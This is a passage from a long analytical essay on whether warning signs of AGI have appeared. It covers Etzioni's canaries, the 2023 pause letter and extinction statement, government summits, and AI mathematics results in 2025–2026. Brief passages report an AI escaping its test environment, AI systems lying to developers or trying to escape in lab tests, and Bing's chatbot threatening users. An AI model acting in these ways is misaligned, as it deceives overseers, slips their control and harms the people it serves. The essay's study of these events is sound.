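Etzioni's first canary was a program that could formulate its own learning problems. He chose it because people still did so much of the work in machine learning. They decided what a program should learn, collected and labelled the data, and defined success, which left the machine only the "last mile" of statistics. He compared learning programs to baby penguins, whose parents catch the fish, digest it and put it in their mouths. A teenager who wants to stop depending on his parents for lifts, by contrast, decides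 for himself to learn to drive, notices that he parks badly and practises parking. Etzioni called this canary probably the most interesting on his list, and Etchemendy thought it the best.

Another canary was the driverless car. Driving requires life-and-death decisions in real time, among unpredictable pedestrians and drivers. Etzioni was happy for limited self-driving cars to go on sale once they reduced accidents, but he would count this warning sign as met only when they drove as well as people. He set a similar standard for AI doctors. Programs could already read some medical images more accurately than humans, but a doctor also has to interview patients, think about complications and consult colleagues.

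The last canary was a limited version of the Turing test. Etzioni had told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do, but Alexa didn't know. He wrote that if Alexa could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, that would also be a canary.

Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and identify red lines that AI must not cross. Until then, he agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The list therefore gave people a reason to wait until a canary collapsed, and Etzioni's wording suggests that one collapse was enough of a signal to act.

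### Which canaries have fallen

| Canary | What Etzioni required | Status | Main reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic" | Met | Chatbots have done this since 2022 or 2023 |
| Formulating learning problems | Choosing what to learn, getting the data, defining success | Partly met | AI has done these steps, but people set the overall aim |
| Driverless cars | "human-level driving" | At least partly met | By 2025 they crashed less than people did, but only in certain cities |
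| AI doctors | A human doctor's abilities across many tasks and unexpected situations | At least partly met | By 2025 AI had beaten doctors in typed consultations with actors |

Etzioni's warning sign for conversation was already starting to appear when he published his list. His question to Alexa was based on a Winograd schema, and three months before publication, researchers at his own institute had reported a score of 90.1% on the full set of schemas. Alexa was a poor guide to what the best language programs could do, and the release of ChatGPT later made this clear to everybody. Looking back on 2023, Etzioni told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the year had been "a wake-up call" and that nobody had anticipated how quickly and dramatically the change would come.

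Taken literally, his article also implies that human-level AI arrived in 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed the three-party Turing test. But Etzioni had told Etchemendy in 2020 that he meant a careful and comprehensive test, not a chat about the weather. He would begin with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay. He said this years before any machine passed, so he was not changing his criteria in response. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics. Etzioni had also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as people, so a machine could fail by performing better than they do.

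The canary for learning problems is harder to judge. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues describe a language model that invented its own programming problems, favoured those that were neither too easy nor impossible, and learned from trying to solve them. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada and colleagues report that their system came up with machine-learning hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. One of the three papers they submitted to a conference workshop scored well enough for acceptance. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by late 2026 AI was speeding up research enough to raise the prospect of a runaway loop. All this comes close to what Etzioni described to Etchemendy, a program that chooses something to learn, labels the data and defines the measure of success. But his article began with a personal motive, like the teenager's, and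 in these systems people supplied the motive. The canary is therefore dead if only the machine's abilities matter, but still alive if the motive is essential.

Driverless cars raise a different difficulty, that of deciding where they must be able to drive. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same areas and found about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. That is better than human-level driving by the measure that matters most. But the cars kept to areas that Waymo had mapped and could get advice from remote staff in situations their software found unclear, whereas a competent human driver can manage in an unfamiliar town.

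Medical AI had reached a similar stage. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in typed consultations with either a Google AI system or one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated the AI higher on 30 of 32 criteria. The system interviewed patients, as Etzioni had required, but it did not physically examine them, and the doctors weren't used to working by text chat.

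We can't settle such cases just by checking whether AI doctors are in general use. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, pointed out within days of Etzioni's article that engineers might develop these abilities but be unable to deploy them because of safety concerns. Laws and licensing could also prevent deployment, and the warning sign would then go unnoticed.

### What Etzioni has said since

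In October 2020, four months after GPT-3 came out, Etzioni told Etchemendy that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He compared the excitement about GPT-3 to that of the 1950s, when a program that proved theorems in logic convinced people that human-level intelligence was near.

By early 2026 Etzioni had co-founded Vercept, a startup that makes AI agents, and he still did not think the situation had fundamentally changed. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had said that the world was seeing the birth of a new digital species. Etzioni disagreed, telling GeekWire that AI agents "are still tools". He mainly cited their unreliability, saying that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on an almost identical one. This is a reasonable argument against saying that AGI has arrived, but a weaker one for staying calm, because he had meant his warning signs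 to appear well before AGI, when machines would presumably still have serious faults.

Etzioni's concerns during 2026 were mostly the ones he had named in 2020. In August, in his GeekWire column *Etzioni on AI*, he agreed with Bill Gates that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base. In October he described a debate with Max Tegmark, a physicist who thinks AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error was to blame when OpenAI's software escaped its test environment that summer. But they agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

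Limiting access is close to the red lines Etzioni had in mind in 2020. But the debate that produced this agreement was about an incident, a warning shot in the broad sense, not a canary. Others who called for action in 2026 also gave reasons that were not on his list. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told CBS News in September that the "exponential" growth of AI was a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down.

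### Would the signs leave enough time?

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed the list as a "middle path" between treating existential risk as immediate and dismissing it. The most detailed criticism was a post on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, which reproduces Etzioni's article with objections between its paragraphs.

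One critic accepted nearly everything Etzioni said about the canaries. The critic agreed that AI could not yet do any of these things, that it was probably more than ten years from formulating its own learning problems, and that AGI would be close once it could. But the critic argued that this made the canaries a bad signal for when to start work. Etzioni's argument requires the canaries to be close enough to AGI that worrying any earlier is pointless, but far enough from it to leave ample time to prepare. Both can be true if, for example, AGI comes fifteen years after AI achieves one of them and preparation takes five. Etzioni estimated neither figure, and the critic thought it naive to expect preparation to consist of off-switches and red lines.

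In his article, Etzioni had argued that preparing for very unlikely disasters because they would be terrible was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell lasts forever. That argument can justify anything, including obedience to an imaginary god who punishes Christians. His critic answered that AGI was much more likely to arrive soon than a person was to have a car accident today, and people still wear seat belts. Writing in the first weeks of Covid-19, the critic also imagined someone who opposed funding pandemic preparation until a local outbreak had begun. A commenter added that research into which kinds of AI would be safest to build is useful only if it comes long before AGI.

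So far the conversation canary has done better than these objections might suggest. Chatbots met its standard by 2023 at the latest, so it gave at least three years' warning of any AGI that arrives after 2026. But the warning did not ensure that anyone used the time well. Etzioni assumed that the main task was identifying red lines, but *‘I am very concerned’* (Bishop, 2026) reports Gates's view that the AI industry had promised to respect certain safety lines and was now crossing them.

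### Deriving canaries from expert judgement

Etzioni chose his signs by intuition, as his critic complained. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) cite his article and propose a more systematic way to choose warning signs. They argue that surveys of when AGI will arrive can't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

Their method starts with an event, such as the arrival of AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. Researchers then ask experts from many fields what stands in the way, and each limitation the experts name becomes a milestone. The researchers should ask each expert only about what that expert knows, so a machine-learning researcher would describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist would describe human abilities that machines lack.

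Next, the experts meet and draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. The experts argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks on the way to something important. These are the canaries, because a breakthrough there could set off rapid progress elsewhere.

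Cremer and Whittlestone tried this using interviews Cremer had conducted with 25 experts, although they drew the map themselves. The map yielded three candidates. The first was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning depended on. The second was flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and revise old interpretations. The third was the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

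None of these is on Etzioni's list, and by this method most of his signs would make poor canaries. Driving and medicine depend on many other abilities, so they would sit near the end of the process, with many arrows coming in and few going out. But Etzioni's signs are much easier to recognise. Anyone can see that a car has no driver, whereas specialists could argue for years about whether a language model has flexible memory. AI now writes grammatically and proves difficult theorems, so either it has acquired the abstract representations these skills were supposed to depend on, or the map was wrong. In either case, the public had no date on which it could see that a canary had fallen.

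Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge most of the paper's weaknesses, including that the maps will be very uncertain, that they could help researchers build dangerous AI faster, and that some canaries might leave little time before the next advance. They prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. They also wanted canaries to prompt public deliberation, such as citizens' assessments of a technology, as well as expert action. They republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

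### Whether the list produced agreement

Etzioni's list did not work as a fire alarm. One of his warning signs has clearly appeared and the others have at least begun to appear, but he has not treated this as the signal he described. Experts have not converged either. In late November 2026, two researchers interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gave different odds that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. One put the chance at about 20% and the other at over 50%. Yudkowsky was also right that the next people to propose a list would write a completely different one.

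Yet there was more agreement beforehand than he had led readers to expect. Etzioni and his LessWrong critic accepted the same four signs, although they were on opposite sides of the debate about AI risk. But the signs had no precise thresholds, nobody had the authority to declare that AI had reached them, and nobody had committed to do anything specific when it did. Grace suggested in 2021 that a deliberately built alarm would need measurable benchmarks and authoritative backing, and a magazine article by one researcher had neither. Its failure is good evidence that publishing a list of signs is not enough, but little evidence about whether an alarm with formal backing would work.

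## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023

Etzioni's list failed partly because nobody with authority backed it. In 2023 people with authority began to warn about AI, which makes that year the first serious candidate for a fire alarm. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and about two months later it had more than 100 million users. According to AISafety.info, some people thought the release had some characteristics of an AGI fire alarm, because it made the public more aware of what AI could do.

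| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces a chatbot for its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, which reached the press a week later |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
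| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Governments meet in Paris |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its statement on superintelligence |

### Bing chat

Before GPT-4 was released, at least one person thought the fire alarm had already gone off. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, had threatened users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. In February 2023 a LessWrong post, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, argued that the chatbot was highly intelligent and out of its makers' control. The writer volunteered to be "one of those weirdos who panic when everyone else is calm", hoping to start a "respectability cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

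Some commenters disagreed. One found Bing scary, but only in ways they had expected. This commenter thought it was about as intelligent as they had predicted GPT-4 would be and that its hostile character mainly showed Microsoft had been careless, and worried that people frightened by Sydney's personality would try to fix the wrong problem. Another thought the alarm had been ringing for years and many people had only just heard it. Even regular readers of a forum where concern about AI was normal disagreed about whether this was the alarm, as Prediction 1 would lead us to expect.

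### The call for a six-month pause

Amid concern about GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The signatories replied, "That point is now." A fire alarm also signals that it is time to act, but it works only if nearly everyone accepts the signal.

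More than 1,000 people signed the letter at first, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Within days the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked onto social media before the institute was ready to check names. Some of the real signatories said they agreed with only part of the letter.

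No major laboratory agreed to pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). Six months later, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. Gizmodo's *Everything That’s Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) made the same point more sarcastically.

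OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and he told the US Senate in May that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). But he did not present this as a response to the letter, and Google continued developing Gemini, its rival to GPT-4.

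Some critics objected to the form of the demand. In *AI safety* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning. It might cover a larger model, but it was unclear whether it also covered a model of the same size with more training of a different kind. He also thought a pause would mostly help OpenAI's competitors catch up. He wanted a "clear articulation of fire alarms, red lines, whatever you want to call them", along with plans for responding to them. So a month after GPT-4 came out, a well-informed researcher who took the danger seriously thought that an alarm still had to be defined.

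Other critics thought the letter made matters worse. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, worried in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023) that it would add to AI hype. The letter's first footnote cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. They responded that the letter distracted people from harm companies were already doing with AI.

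The letter had more effect on what people felt able to say about AI than on its development. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter's organisers had failed to secure a pause but had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears".

### Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction

Geoffrey Hinton did more than almost anyone to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He told the New York Times that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did.

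Hinton said he changed his mind partly because GPT-4, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, knew far more facts than any person. This suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also cited the ability of digital systems, which people lack, to run many copies of the same model that each learn something different and then share it all at once.

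Hinton had not signed the call for a pause, and explained that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. His silence fits Yudkowsky's argument that people hide their worry, and he was one of the most eminent researchers in the field. But Hinton said he had kept quiet because of what he owed his employer, and did not mention a fear of looking foolish.

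Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction, the centre wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make this easier and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. This reasoning was close to Yudkowsky's own diagnosis, and the statement was the nearest thing in 2023 to a deliberate fire alarm.

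More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI when it came out, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton and Bengio, as well as the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

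The statement was easy to sign because it committed nobody to anything, and it left room for disagreement about what it meant. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI would cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk worth taking seriously without panicking. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

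Schneier's case shows how hard it is to create common knowledge with an open letter. Readers can learn little about what each signatory believes from a sentence vague enough for hundreds of people to sign. After May 2023 everyone in the field knew that many of its leaders were willing to publicly link AI with extinction, but not whether those leaders thought AGI was near. The leaders also had not agreed on what to do.

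### The laboratory heads and Yann LeCun

Prediction 4 was that heads of major AI research groups would still be publicly dismissing the danger when AGI was nearly complete. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran the three laboratories that most people thought were closest to AGI, so their signatures count against this prediction.

But these signatures showed little change of opinion. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and also signed in 2023, had said in 2011 that AI was his greatest worry for the century. Yudkowsky could have known this in 2017, so he was presumably thinking of other research leaders, or expected the worried ones to keep quiet. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are better evidence that opinion had changed, although neither ran a company.

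The Center for AI Safety pointed out that no leader of Meta signed the extinction statement. On the day it appeared, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and best-known researcher, wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, mainly because it did not exist. He thought it was premature to discuss how to make an AI as intelligent as a dog safe until researchers had a basic design for one. In June he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, had joined him in April in arguing publicly against the pause.

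LeCun was confident because he thought that language models could not plan and did not understand the physical world, and that human-level AI would need a different design. He compared worrying about its safety to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe before anyone had invented one. The comparison is fair if researchers will have time to study the new design before it becomes dangerous, but LeCun assumed they would. Yudkowsky's main complaint in 2017 was that people who thought it too early to start work on safety never said what they were waiting for.

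MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in a strategy update that GPT-4 had made it seem more plausible to some of its staff that AGI would need few or no further advances in algorithms (MIRI, 2024). LeCun looked at the same systems and thought the essential ideas were still missing. So a great advance in AI had not settled how many more breakthroughs were needed, which matches Prediction 3.

LeCun's stance makes 2023 consistent with Prediction 4 only if Yudkowsky meant that one or two heads of research groups would be dismissive. If he meant that most would be, 2023 does not fit, because the heads of the three leading laboratories had signed a warning. The second reading is fairer, since almost any field has a prominent dissenter. But the prediction is about the last stretch before AGI, so what these people say later will be stronger evidence.

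### What people were afraid of

Yudkowsky had also predicted that any general panic would rest on bad reasoning, focus on minor dangers and have nothing to do with real timelines (Prediction 5). Concern about AI did spread in 2023, though "panic" is too strong a word for it. In a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

The experts' concern does not fit the prediction well. It followed the release of systems that were much more capable than earlier ones, and it was about extinction, not a minor danger. Hinton gave a technical argument that other researchers could examine and reject. MIRI, which might have been expected to criticize others' reasoning, called the response of the public and policymakers "pretty reasonable".

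The wider public debate fits the prediction somewhat better. The signatories of the pause letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control over civilisation. Sydney caused much alarm in February, but its strange behaviour was better evidence of Microsoft's haste than of how close AGI was.

Some critics thought the whole reaction was irrational. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) called 2023 and the first part of 2024 "banner years" for AI technopanics, meaning intense public and political reactions to a new technology. If they are right, Yudkowsky correctly predicted a badly reasoned panic, though they consider his own warnings part of it.

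### Ten years becomes a respectable forecast

By the end of 2023, it was no longer eccentric to say that AGI was 10 to 15 years away. Hinton had estimated, without much confidence, that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years. OpenAI's leaders had written in May that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast for AGI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person had said 52.

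Even LeCun, the best-known sceptic, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. People could therefore say that AGI might be ten years off without risking their reputations. Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers also moved towards earlier dates.

Prediction 6 was that such forecasts would become respectable only very near the end, if at all. They have now been respectable for more than three years. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, "very near the end" will be a slight but forgivable exaggeration. If it arrives in the late 2030s, Yudkowsky will have been plainly wrong, as will the people who predicted in 2023 that it was ten years away.

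### What surprised Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky did not sign the call for a pause, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. He also wrote that friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the risk of extinction, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was a saner reaction than any he had got from the industry in 20 years. In an interview that week, he said he had assumed the idea of stopping had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong.

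This comes close to admitting a mistake, though not one about fire alarms. The reaction he described fits his theory quite well, because someone who hears about AGI for the first time has no colleagues whose calm they need to match and can say what they think.

The reaction to the article also showed that a person could still look foolish for warning about AI. The day after it appeared, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed. Later that year, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe, while senators listened and their staff took notes. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the beginning of the year, and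 that it had been "positively surprised" by the response to the TIME article. MIRI became less hopeful about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about an international agreement to halt AI development. By its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was communicating with the public and changing policy.

This is the best evidence in 2023 against Prediction 2, which said that people would never be able to call AGI imminent and act on it without fear of looking foolish. The fear had clearly lessened but not disappeared. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes two estimates from Hinton. He called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, but in April 2024 he said that he actually put the existential risk above 50%, and that he usually gave a lower figure because other people he knew were less worried. Adjusting an estimate towards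 the views of well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but if everyone does it, the group will sound calmer than its members are, much like the students in the smoky room.

By 2025 Yudkowsky was gloomier again. He and Nate Soares wrote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity had so far met the warning signs with "a collective shrug". They meant AI systems lying to their developers or trying to escape in laboratory tests, events that people in 2010 had expected would make the world take notice. Shortly before the book came out, Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quoted Yudkowsky as saying, "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist."

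### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments responded to the warnings of 2023 within months. In November the UK held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test AI models for dangers, and the leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test models before release. These measures did not slow AI development, but no government had done anything comparable before ChatGPT.

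The first major attempt to turn the concern into binding law in the United States failed. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Developers who did not take reasonable care could also have been held liable for catastrophes. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

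Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and a year later he signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, so the veto is weak evidence that concern had faded. The opposition to the bill does show how little the extinction statement had committed its signatories to. Altman had signed the statement, and 15 months later his company opposed the bill, which was aimed at catastrophic risks.

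The change of tone was much clearer in Paris. The organisers had replaced "Safety" in the summit's name with "Action", and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. About 60 countries signed a declaration that put much less weight on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley one. The United States and Britain refused to sign, though Britain complained that the text said too little about national security. A few days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

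Altman's tone had changed too. In May 2023 he had suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. When he returned in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies could release such models would be "disastrous".

The public did not follow the politicians, and its concern about AI jumped in the year of ChatGPT and barely declined afterwards. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The survey question doesn't measure how many people were worried about AGI.

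In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

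The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this time. In 2023 they had only needed to agree that a risk deserved priority, but a ban would have stopped work they were spending billions of dollars on. No government had adopted the ban by the end of 2025.

### Whether an alarm can fade

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay concluded in 2023 that the fire alarm had rung and that he had been wrong. One of them acknowledged that this judgement could prove wrong if the concern lasted only a year or so and people then dismissed it as a stale problem from 2023 until it was too late.

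The reaction of 2023 faded, but that alone does not prove there was no alarm. Real fire alarms also stop, and people go back in once someone has checked the building. In this case, nobody had shown by 2025 that the danger was smaller than it had looked in 2023. AI had become more capable, and Hinton and Bengio were as worried as before. Governments changed their tone because they had new leaders, wanted investment and feared falling behind other countries.

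Common knowledge that it was time to act should also have lasted longer. If everyone had known in 2023 that everyone else thought so, Vance would have seemed reckless when he dismissed the subject in front of world leaders two years later. He could dismiss it because there had never been such an agreement. Even at the height of the concern, LeCun thought the discussion premature, Schneier doubted the statement he had just signed, and no laboratory would stop first.

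By the definition that matters for Prediction 1, there was no fire alarm in 2023, despite many warning signs. The year fits Grace's expectation that concern would rise in steps better than it fits Yudkowsky's expectation that opinion would barely move. Public concern rose by a step in 2023 and was still at about the same level two years later, even though governments had turned to other priorities.

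## Mathematics, from the 2025 Olympiad to the proofs of late 2026

In 2023 people could look at GPT-4 and disagree about its abilities. Mathematics leaves less room for disagreement because a proof is either right or wrong. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, was also a common example of a possible alarm. AISafety.info used that example and noted that a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold in 2024, and that there was no consensus that one more point would make AGI imminent.

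### The Olympiad forecasts

In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to progress more gradually than Yudkowsky did, published both their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the 2025 Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano later explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, that he had started below 4% and raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cut-offs.

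Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

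In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet and no tools, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of the model's developers as saying that they had not used a narrow method designed for the task.

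The result favoured Yudkowsky's forecast, but it did not alarm many people. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress, because of bad luck with the problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had managed four out of six the year before, as Epoch AI had pointed out before the contest in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*

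A few people had expected the medal to matter more than it did. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* predicted that little of fundamental importance would be left once AI could beat people at mathematics. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet, asked how winning such bets could get people to change their minds, and nobody seems to have found a way. In July 2026 AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. By then AI was solving problems that no human had solved, and success in school contests was no longer remarkable.

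### From one result to hundreds

The move to research mathematics began in May 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scott Aaronson covered the result in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026). The model exceeded Erdős's conjectured limit by a minuscule amount, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon improved greatly on the model's result. A week later, in *On hope* (2026), Aaronson complained that some of his readers still denied that AI had solved any important problem.

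| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model refutes Erdős's unit-distance conjecture |
| 1 August | OpenAI publishes ten advances on long-standing problems |
| Early September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 21 September | OpenAI reports that the same model has resolved over 100 more open problems |
| 5 October | A paper refutes the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, using an algorithm found by Anthropic's Claude |
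| 6 October | OpenAI releases 372 results |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |
| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI separately prove Valiant's conjecture, a relative of the famous P versus NP problem |
| 2 December | Anthropic posts Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem |

Navier–Stokes was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's model showed that they can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had begun training the model only on 28 August. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it wrote that the pace of progress had surprised its mathematicians.

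The release of 6 October was much larger, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

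A success rate of about 9% is consistent with adverse selection, since the problems the model solved were presumably the ones that suited it. But they were significant problems. They included the Unique Games Conjecture, on which much of the theory of approximate solutions to hard problems depends, and finding a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer steps than most experts had thought possible.

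The invariant subspace problem is the decades-old question of whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. According to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude constructed a transformation that does not, in a five-page paper.

### Why the 3SUM result was a surprise

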